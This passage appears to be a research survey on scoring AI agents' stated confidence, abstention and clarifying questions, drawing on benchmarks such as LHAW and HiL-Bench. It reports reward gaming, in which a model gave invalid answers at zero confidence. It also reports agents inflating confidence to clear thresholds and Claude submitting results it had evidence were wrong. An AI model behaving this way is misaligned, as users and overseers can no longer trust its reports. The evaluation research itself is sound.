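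Averaging also removes the need to pick one threshold, but giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice. Other weightings produce other proper scoring rules, a result that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces to work from 1966 and 1989. For example, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. The weighting can change which forecaster scores better, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the Brier and logarithmic scores rank two sets of forecasts differently.

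The scaling of the payoffs also affects how heavily confident errors are penalized. If the evaluator averages the original penalty of t/(1 − t), a wrong answer stated with confidence r scores r + ln(1 − r), which is −1.40 at 90 percent confidence and −3.62 at 99 percent. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that reporting true confidence still maximizes the expected score under this rule, but overconfidence lowers it more than an equal amount of underconfidence does.

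The half point for being right is necessary because, under the Brier score alone, an agent can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence. With the half point, an honest agent whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p²/2, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) produced the failure in a toy task. A model trained with a logarithmic reward learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had no calibration error and no right answers. When the reward combined correctness with the Brier score, the model reached 34.4 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

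### Whether stated confidence governs behaviour

An agent may report its confidence honestly but not act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 points, and asked the model to answer or abstain and to state its confidence. It did not give the confidence threshold that the penalty implies.

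Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision to answer or abstain matches the best decision given its stated confidence. A model that states 80 percent confidence should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, because the threshold for answering is 50 percent. It should abstain when the penalty is 10, because the threshold rises to about 91 percent.

The models answered almost every question at every penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67 percent, but its decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 26 percent of the questions. Its average score, divided by 1 plus the penalty to make different penalties comparable, was −0.54. If a program had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score would have been −0.09. The same correction raised the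 scores of all ten models on this test, though none became positive. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain had almost no effect.

High policy consistency can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest figure in that comparison, 62 percent, although it was badly overconfident. A model that always answers with 100 percent stated confidence is perfectly consistent, however often it is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to report a score from a proper scoring rule alongside policy consistency.

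Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first measured each model's confidence without allowing it to abstain. Their main measure was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then added abstaining as a fifth option and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer.

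GPT-4o, an older model, abstained on 57 percent of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. To test whether confidence causes the model to answer or abstain, the researchers took another model, Gemma 3 27B, and added or subtracted a pattern in its internal activations that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. Abstention ranged from 66.5 percent at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7 percent at the strongest shift towards high confidence.

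In the last phase, the prompt stated a threshold, and the models abstained more often as it rose. GPT-4o was far too cautious, however. At 80 percent confidence, it already abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46 percent. The models' stated confidence, which the researchers collected separately, also helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed, though it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

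The two studies mostly measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence affects which questions a model skips, while Wang and colleagues show that a higher penalty hardly changes how many it skips. A model that skips the 3 percent of questions it is least certain about, whatever the penalty, would fit both results.

The studies differ on whether instructions can move the cut-off. One explanation is that a stated threshold saves the model from working it out from the penalty. The models that Wang and colleagues tested can easily do that calculation, so they probably did not attempt it. But a stated threshold isn't always enough, since Moon's small models received one and mostly did not follow it. Wording also mattered in the causal study by Kumaran and colleagues. Gemma rarely abstained with the original threshold prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used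 the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. They left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4 percent of the questions when abstention was optional.

The causal study therefore shows only that confidence can control abstention under suitable instructions, not that it normally does. Its models also answered with a single number and no reasoning, while an agent reasons and calls tools before it acts. A shop should not assume that an agent reporting 60 percent confidence will abstain unless a test on that agent shows that it does.

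### Turning "probably" into a number

Agents talking to customers rarely give percentages. To score a hedge such as "probably", a grader must first turn it into a number, using either a fixed list or a model judge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its list from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". A list takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't cover every phrase an agent might use.

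*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) instead uses a model judge to rate how certain an answer sounds from 0 to 1, with 0 for an answer that avoids the question. This fits the averaged threshold score, where a confidence of 0 earns 0 points, the same as an abstention. But the ratings are imprecise. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 385 for a judge of this type, or a typical error of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also finds that models put probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them the wrong values.

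If the agent means 60 percent and the judge reads 80, the averaged score falls by an expected 0.02, which is half the squared error. The misreading matters more when a shop applies a threshold of 0.75, because it turns an abstention into a cancellation. Such misreadings arise partly because readers interpret the same phrase differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents each hedge as a spread of perceived confidence, fitted to the ratings of three model judges. An evaluator who controls the prompt can avoid most of the guessing by defining the words in advance. Kumaran and colleagues defined ten phrases this way, with "likely" meaning 60 to 70 percent and "highly likely" meaning 80 to 90 percent.

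An agent might hedge every answer to protect itself. If agent A always writes "probably" and the grader reads it as 70 percent, the agent earns 0.245 points per answer on the averaged score. That is more than the 0.2 it would earn by always claiming certainty, but less than the 0.292 it would earn by expressing more confidence in its strong answers than in its weak ones.

A cruder rule would make hedging every answer the best strategy. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for any right answer, −1 for a confident error and −0.5 for a hedged error. Hedging then halves the penalty for an error without lowering the score for a right answer. A proper score prevents this by also giving less for a hedged right answer than for a confident one. At present, too little hedging may be more common than too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favored helpfulness and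 decisiveness over expressing doubt.

Model judges may discourage hedging further. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that they were biased against answers containing expressions of uncertainty, even when they were asked only to judge whether the answer was correct. Human graders were barely affected, and their accuracy fell from 87.3 to 87.0 percent when answers contained weakening phrases. The model judges tested were from 2024 or earlier. An evaluator can check a newer judge by giving it the same answer with and without the hedge.

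### Forecasting success on long tasks

On a task with many steps, the useful forecast is whether the whole attempt will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected this forecast for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes. A second agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, gave the forecast before the work started, during it, or after reading the finished code.

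| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | Best Brier score of any method | Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last column is p(1 − p), the Brier score of always forecasting the success rate p. Every forecasting method that Kaddour and colleagues tried did worse than this. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which didn't have the base rate, but a company could estimate it from earlier tasks.

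Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Doubt during the work didn't predict failure either. Claude's average forecast of success dropped from 58 to 17 percent between the first and third quarters of the attempt, but the drop was larger on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

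Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, plausible fix an 85 percent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25 percent chance. The fix failed. Across the 100 tasks, asking for bugs lowered Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. But it lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for correct and incorrect code, and simple rescaling reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01.

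An agent's forecast should also change as it works, for example by falling after a damaging action. Raghu and colleagues score the forecast at every step against the final result and add up the scores using fixed weights. If the score for each step is strictly proper, the agent does best by being honest at every step.

In their work on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 145 of the 308 usable episodes reached the step limit without a result. These were about three times as long as the finished episodes, which suggests harder tasks, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. Scoring only finished episodes therefore leaves out many of the cases where the agent's confidence is least justified.

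Training can improve these forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the final outcome in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks. The training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company can use the first ability to decide which tasks to give the agent, but would need the second to stop a particular attempt before it goes wrong.

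### A doubtful bank transfer

A bank customer asks an agent to pay her landlord, who appears twice in her list of payees with different account numbers. The agent writes, "I am not certain this is the right account", and makes the transfer. Suppose the grader reads this statement as 60 percent confidence, and the account does have a 60 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that the bank sets a penalty of 9 for a wrong transfer, which means the agent should be at least 90 percent confident before making one.

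| What the agent does | Averaged confidence score if right | If wrong | Expected confidence score | Expected score for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers and states 60 percent | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.18 | −3 |
| Transfers and states 90 percent | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.135 | −3 |

The honest statement is worth 0.045 points more than the exaggerated one, but both agents have an expected loss of 3 points on the transfer, and they would have lost none by holding back. The confidence score measures only whether the warning was accurate. It is calculated as if a program withheld the answer at every threshold above 60 percent, but here nothing stopped the payment. An evaluator should report the two scores separately, so that accurately stated doubt can't offset a reckless transfer.

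Policy consistency would correctly mark this transfer as a mistake, since 60 percent is below the threshold. But if the agent had claimed 95 percent, the same transfer would have counted as consistent, so an agent scored only on this measure has a reason to drop the warning. A bank creates the same incentive if it allows transfers only when the agent states more than 90 percent confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses how agents can gain by inflating their reports in such a system. A proper score penalises inflated confidence, but a large enough reward for completed transfers can outweigh the penalty.

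The warning may still be of some use. A customer who reads it might check the account and ask the bank to recall the money, while an error without a warning could go unnoticed until the landlord complains. If the warning allowed the bank to halve the average loss from a wrong transfer, the penalty would fall from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold to about 82 percent. That is still well above 60 percent, so the agent should not have made the transfer. If the money does go to the wrong account, a count of confident errors will leave out the transfer because the agent hedged, so a benchmark also has to count wrong actions that came with a warning.

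## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

The bank customer with two payees could have told the agent in one message which account belonged to her landlord. Under the penalty rule, the agent gets no credit for asking her, but an evaluator who quantifies the burden of asking can work out when an agent should ask.

### The price of a question

As before, a success pays 1, an error costs L and an abstention pays 0. Let a question cost k, and suppose for now that the reply settles the matter and the agent then succeeds. If the agent's best guess has probability p of being right, its three options have these expected values:

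- acting: p − L(1 − p)
- abstaining: 0
- asking: 1 − k

Asking beats abstaining whenever k is below 1. It beats acting when

1 − k > p − L(1 − p), which means p < 1 − k/(1 + L).

The same rule can be read as comparing the penalty for asking, k, with the value of the reply. A success scores 1 + L more than an error, and an agent that acts on its guess errs with probability 1 − p. The reply is therefore worth (1 + L)(1 − p) to that agent, and it should ask if this is more than k.

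| Cost of an error, L | Agent cannot ask: act above | k = 0.2: ask below | k = 0.5: ask below | k = 0.2, half of replies help: ask below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the shop, a correct cancellation saves 4 dollars and a wrong one costs 12, so L is 3. Setting k to 0.2 values the customer's time and patience at 80 cents. Suppose the agent is 85 percent sure which order she means. If nobody can answer a question, it should cancel, because the cut-off is 0.75. If she can answer, the cut-off rises to 0.95, so it should ask. When two orders are equally likely, the expected score is −1 for guessing, 0 for declining and 0.8 for asking.

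The last column of the table covers questions that may not settle anything. The customer might reply "the recent one" or not reply at all. Suppose the reply settles the matter with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Its best option without the reply is worth V, which is p − L(1 − p) if it would act and 0 if it would abstain. Asking is then worth q + (1 − q)V − k, which is more than V when q(1 − V) > k. For an agent that would otherwise act, this becomes

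p < 1 − k/(q(1 + L)).

The effective penalty for settling a matter by asking is k/q. With q = 0.5, k = 0.2 and L = 3, the cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If q is below k, the question is never worth asking.

An agent may also fail after a perfect reply because the task is too hard for it. Suppose it guesses the missing detail correctly with probability g, always fails when it guesses wrong, and succeeds with probability s when it has the right detail. The reply raises its chance of success from gs to s, so the value of the reply to an agent that would otherwise act is (1 + L)s(1 − g). A weak agent therefore gains less from asking than a strong one.

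### Removing details to see what they were worth

To use the rule, an evaluator has to know how much a missing detail lowers the chance of success. *LHAW*, published by Scale AI in February 2026, measures this by removing details from tasks and running agents on the incomplete versions. It draws tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents call tools from many services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents make difficult software changes. The researchers kept tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so later failures would mostly reflect the missing detail.

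In *LHAW*, a language model lists the removable details in a task. A detail can belong to the goal (what to produce), the constraints (thresholds and rules), the input (which file or source to use) or the context (background such as jargon and business rules). The model rates how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. It then rewrites the task without one or two details, favouring those that are hard to guess and damaging to get wrong. For example, one payroll task tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version names the files and the spreadsheet to create but leaves out the calculation, although a column headed "Total Earnings" remains as a clue.

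The researchers then ran agents several times on each shortened task and sorted the 285 variants in the final set by what happened.

| Class | Runs without the detail | Variants | Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, pass@3 without and with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All fail | 121 | 14% and 70% |
| Divergent | Some succeed, and the end results differ | 94 | 73% and 77% |
| Benign | All succeed with the same end result | 70 | 90% and 100% |

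They discarded variants that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "Find all users", which is still a clear request, so the agent has no reason to ask a question before listing every user.

The sorting in effect estimates p by experiment. In the benign class p is close to 1, so even a question that is little trouble to answer is a waste. The reply can be worth nearly as much as the task itself in the outcome-critical class, where p is close to 0. On MCP-Atlas, almost all of the improvement from asking came from outcome-critical tasks. GPT-5.2 did worse on the benign tasks when it could ask, falling from 95 to 85 percent, though this is a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

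The classes partly depend on which agents the researchers ran. Without asking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.2 solved none. A small number of runs can also mislead, since an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing three runs in a row. A benign label doesn't prove that the agent had grounds for its choice, since a habit such as always cancelling the newest order can happen to match the reference answer.

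An outcome-critical label shows that the agent needed the missing detail, but not that asking for it would have let the agent complete the task. On TheAgentCompany's outcome-critical variants, Opus 4.5 solved 7 percent of tasks without a user to ask and only 20 percent with one, compared with 54 percent when it had the original instructions.

### Gain per question

The simulated user in these tests has access to the original task. It answers questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its judgement on everything else. Gain per question is the improvement in score, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions the agent asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both improved their pass@3 by 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 runs and GPT-5.2 about 480, so their gains were 0.17 and 0.07 points per question.

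GPT-5.2 looks like the clearest case of asking too often. It asked questions in 97 percent of its runs on MCP-Atlas, 87 percent on TheAgentCompany and 81 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. On MCP-Atlas, a model judge found needless questions in 38 percent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked, against 8 to 22 percent for the other models. Gemini 3 Flash asked too rarely, in 50, 32 and 0 percent of its runs on the three benchmarks. But on SWE-Bench Pro, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69 to 91 percent, while Sonnet asked in only 11 percent of its runs and its score stayed at 79 percent.

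A high gain per question can also come from asking too little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18 percent of runs and improved by 4.8 points, less than GPT-5.2 did. An agent that asked one excellent question and guessed everywhere else would have a high gain per question but a small total gain. An agent following the decision rule avoids this because it keeps asking as long as the next reply is worth more than k.

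*LHAW* gives a rough idea of how much additional questions help. One experiment varied what Sonnet's instructions said about the user and measured the checkpoint score, which gives partial credit for completed parts of a task. When the instructions described a busy executive whom the agent should rarely disturb, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When they didn't describe the user, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When they described a supervisor who was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions thus added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

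Some of the reported gains appear small enough to be chance variation between runs. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its checkpoint score was 7 points higher in the runs where it had the option to ask.

### Asking on the wrong tasks

A developer whose agent asks too often can tell it to ask less, but the agent may then also stop asking when it should. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched pairs of data-science tasks, each with a clear and an unclear version. In 51 pairs, the unclear version leaves open which data column the agent should predict. For a task about bicycle rentals, the researchers renamed the column "count" to "val_1" and added an invented column, "val_2", with the same spread of values. In the other 61 pairs, the unclear version omits the measure used to score the predictions.

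A permissive prompt allowed the agent to ask one question before starting. A conservative prompt added that the agent should ask only if the task and data did not already answer the question, and that needless questions carried a penalty.

| Model and missing detail | Permissive: asks on unclear tasks | Permissive: asks on clear tasks | Conservative: asks on unclear tasks | Conservative: asks on clear tasks |
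|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, column | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, column | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, column | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, measure | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, measure | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, measure | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

For most models, the prompt raised or lowered how often they asked questions on both kinds of task. Haiku asked every time under the permissive prompt, and its questions on the clear tasks were mostly about style. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to distinguishing the two kinds of task, and with the conservative prompt it was nearly perfect on the missing column.

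Stoisser and colleagues combine the two rates into a calibration score that is 0 for an agent that always asks or never asks. The score leaves out the penalties for questions and errors, which can decide which prompt is better. For GPT-5.4 and the missing column, suppose that half of all tasks are unclear, that a silent guess is right half the time and that a reply always resolves the ambiguity. If errors carry no penalty beyond the lost success, the permissive prompt is better as long as k is below 0.25. At L = 3 it is better for any k below 1, even though the agent asks needless questions on 65 percent of the clear tasks.

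Clarifying questions helped when the agent asked them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the clear column tasks and 0.32 on the unclear ones, and asking one question raised the latter score to 0.52. A language model answered the questions, always truthfully and immediately, so a real colleague would probably help less.

The researchers also read the records of runs in which the agent could not ask. On the unclear column tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in 64 percent of its runs, but never invited the user to change its choice in the final answer. When the scoring measure was missing, four of the five models never mentioned it in their reasoning. A prompt that encourages questions might be enough for an agent that notices a gap and carries on, but an agent that misses the gap needs a better way of detecting it.

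### The same model in different software

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model, assembles the text it reads and passes its tool calls to the environment. Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, and each pairing of model and harness ran every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 percent of the runs on incomplete versions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses.

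Nobody replied to those questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of a reply by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This moved NullClaw from 2.3 points behind the harness Codex to 6.4 points ahead. A company that tested a model in one harness and deployed it in another could therefore misjudge how often its agent would ask. However, almost all of the spread comes from NullClaw, so four harnesses are too few to show that the harness generally matters more than the model.

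The estimated gain also depended on what information was missing. When the task didn't state the goal, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When it left out a constraint, success would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 percent, because agents seldom asked. They completed 77.5 percent of those tasks, more than with full instructions, but violated the missing constraint every time. Agents can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing, which is harder to do when the goal is missing. The agents that kept working without a scoring measure in the data-science tests had the same problem.

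It is hard to blame the agent for some of these failures, since it couldn't have known the rule existed. The estimates are also generous, because they are calculated as if every question would have brought back all the missing information, and they include no penalty for asking.

### Searching again, and asking too late

An agent that is unsure can often search for more information before asking anyone. The rule also applies to searching, with k as the cost of the search and q as the chance that it settles the matter. Looking up the sister's lamp takes the shop almost no effort and is almost certain to work. But no search of the shop's records can reveal which of two orders the customer has in mind, so q is 0 and further searching is wasted however small k is. Tests of search agents on vague or mistaken queries have found that searching repeatedly instead of asking often does worse than guessing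 immediately. One likely reason is that the agent bases each new search on its first misreading.

Delay hurts an agent's work even when the agent eventually asks, because it may already have built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this on 84 of the variants from *LHAW*, with four models and more than 6,000 runs. They prevented the agent from asking and instead inserted the missing detail as a user message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the same model needed on average with full instructions. The table covers the two kinds of detail with the clearest results. It gives pass@3 when the agent never learned the detail, then the change from that figure when the agent had full instructions or learned the detail at each point.

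| Benchmark and missing detail | Pass@3, never learned | Change with full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | +0.37 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.29 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

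On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a task raised success by 0.38 over never learning it, while learning it at 30 percent raised success by only 0.10. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, asking is worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 30 percent. For goals on SWE-Bench Pro, the gain stayed above 0.2 at every point, so even a very late question would be worth asking.

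Gulati and colleagues conclude that a reply past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no reply. Their figures show this clearly only for replies about inputs on MCP-Atlas. Late replies about goals made no difference there, and on SWE-Bench Pro late replies about either goals or inputs still helped. Each result is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In three cases, all on SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with a delayed detail than with full instructions, which is probably due to chance. On TheAgentCompany, agents solved so few tasks even with full instructions that the timing of replies made no visible difference.

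The researchers attribute the decline to commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. If that share is C and the agent can't undo those actions, the reply keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. C rises quickly when the goal is wrong, because the goal affects nearly everything the agent does, while a wrong input file affects only the steps that use it.

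In 300 further runs on TheAgentCompany, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its runs, on average 43 percent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking at either point would be too late for an unclear goal on MCP-Atlas. This comparison is loose because the evidence that delay hurts comes from benchmarks other than TheAgentCompany.

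A sensible agent would start with quick look-ups, such as checking the files, because they may answer the question. If they don't, it would ask before taking any step that it can't undo or that much later work depends on.

### When nobody knows the price

The main objection to this is that nobody knows k. *LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts someone, delays the work and, if done too often, reduces trust. The researchers measured none of these and left combining the drawbacks and benefits to future work. The value of k surely also differs between a customer waiting in a chat and a manager in a meeting, and a fifth question probably annoys people more than the first.

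The decision often doesn't require an exact value of k. The cut-off depends on k only through k/(1 + L), so a mistake about k matters less when the penalty for errors, L, is large. If the shop assumed k was 0.2 and it is really 0.4, correcting the mistake lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.60 at L = 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.90 at L = 3.

An evaluator can also report scores for a range of penalties, so that each company can look up the one that fits its situation. The question counts and checkpoint scores in *LHAW* are enough for a rough version. The table below takes each model's average score on MCP-Atlas when it can ask a user questions, and subtracts k for each question it asks per run. It treats partial credit as the value of the work and sets L to 0.

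| Model | Questions per run | Score without a user | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

When questions carry no penalty (k = 0), the last three models are practically level. At k = 0.1, GPT-5.2 is already well behind, and above about 0.14 the penalty for its questions exceeds their benefit. The other three break even between 0.33 and 0.38. Opus leads at every k up to 0.2, so a company choosing among these four would not need to know k precisely unless it were very high.

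Scoring an agent under a range of penalties for asking questions shows how it would fare if its habits stayed fixed, but a good agent would ask less as the penalty rose. To test that, an evaluator has to tell the agent the penalty, just as Kalai and colleagues want prompts to state the penalty for a wrong answer. The evidence that agents would respond well is mixed. Sonnet asked the busy executive fewer questions and still asked them mostly on tasks where the missing detail mattered. But in the data-science tests, the warning about needless questions made several models almost entirely stop asking about a missing measure.

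The shop can also calculate the highest price at which asking is worthwhile in a particular case. With two equally likely orders and L = 3, the agent should ask as long as the question costs less than the 4 dollars a correct cancellation saves. If an earlier message makes the agent 97 percent sure that the customer means the lamp, the reply is worth only 0.12, or 48 cents. The agent should then go ahead without asking if a question costs 80 cents, as the shop estimates, but should ask if it costs 40 cents.

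## Scoring the quality of the questions asked

A penalty per question does not reflect the question's quality. A customer with two open orders takes about as long to answer "Could you give me more details?" as "Do you mean the kettle or the lamp?", but her answer to the vague question may not tell the agent which order she means. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 therefore score what an agent's questions achieved as well as how many it asked.

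### Gaps that surface during the work

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, a set of plain-language questions that an agent answers by writing a database query. Annotators edited each task to contain three to five gaps, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42 percent are missing facts, 36 percent are ambiguous requests and 22 percent are contradictions. The annotators recorded the answer to each blocker in a registry hidden from the agent, along with example questions that should obtain that answer.

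Many of these gaps don't show in the request. A database task may mention an "overall" rating, and the agent has to open the database to find that it has seven rating columns with similar labels. To check that exploration mattered, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database. It resolved 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 61 percent when it could explore. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions before it starts.

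The agent puts its questions to a simulated human, a language model that compares each question with the registry. If the question targets a blocker, the model returns the recorded answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers gets the answer to only one. The simulated human accepted 91 percent of the questions labeled relevant by people.

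Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that models could pass without asking questions. They also required at least one model to come close to a 90 percent pass rate when given all the answers at the start.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of the blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

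Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five blockers, asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent. An ordinary average would be 44 percent.

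The table gives results for four models. The first column of figures is pass@3 when all the answers are supplied, and the second is pass@3 when the agent has to ask for them.

| Model and type of task | Answers supplied | Has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
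| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Pass rates fall steeply partly because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. An agent with a 61.2 percent chance of resolving each blocker, independently of the others, would resolve all four blockers of a typical database task in 14 percent of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36 percent of tasks. Claude's actual pass rate of 39.3 percent is close to that. Claude asked about most of the blockers, so the drop from 90.7 percent makes its questions look worse than they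 were.

Late questions may also account for some of the drop.

A later table from Trinh and colleagues adds newer models. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall Ask-F1, 53 percent, and passed 32 percent of the coding tasks, far more than any model in the first group. Its overall pass rate was 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives margins of error of about 5 points on such figures, so the two models are practically level.

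### How each family of models fails

Trinh and colleagues used a model judge to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models failed mostly by acting on wrong beliefs. They asked fewer than two questions per task, but over half of those questions were relevant, so their main weakness was failing to detect that information was missing. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, it wrote a query using a column that, according to the business notes, did not exist.

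Claude noticed more gaps but often did nothing about them. The judge counted 20 failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented information on database tasks where it could ask questions. In 8 of these, Claude submitted a result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong. Claude also tended to explore at length without running the query the task needed.

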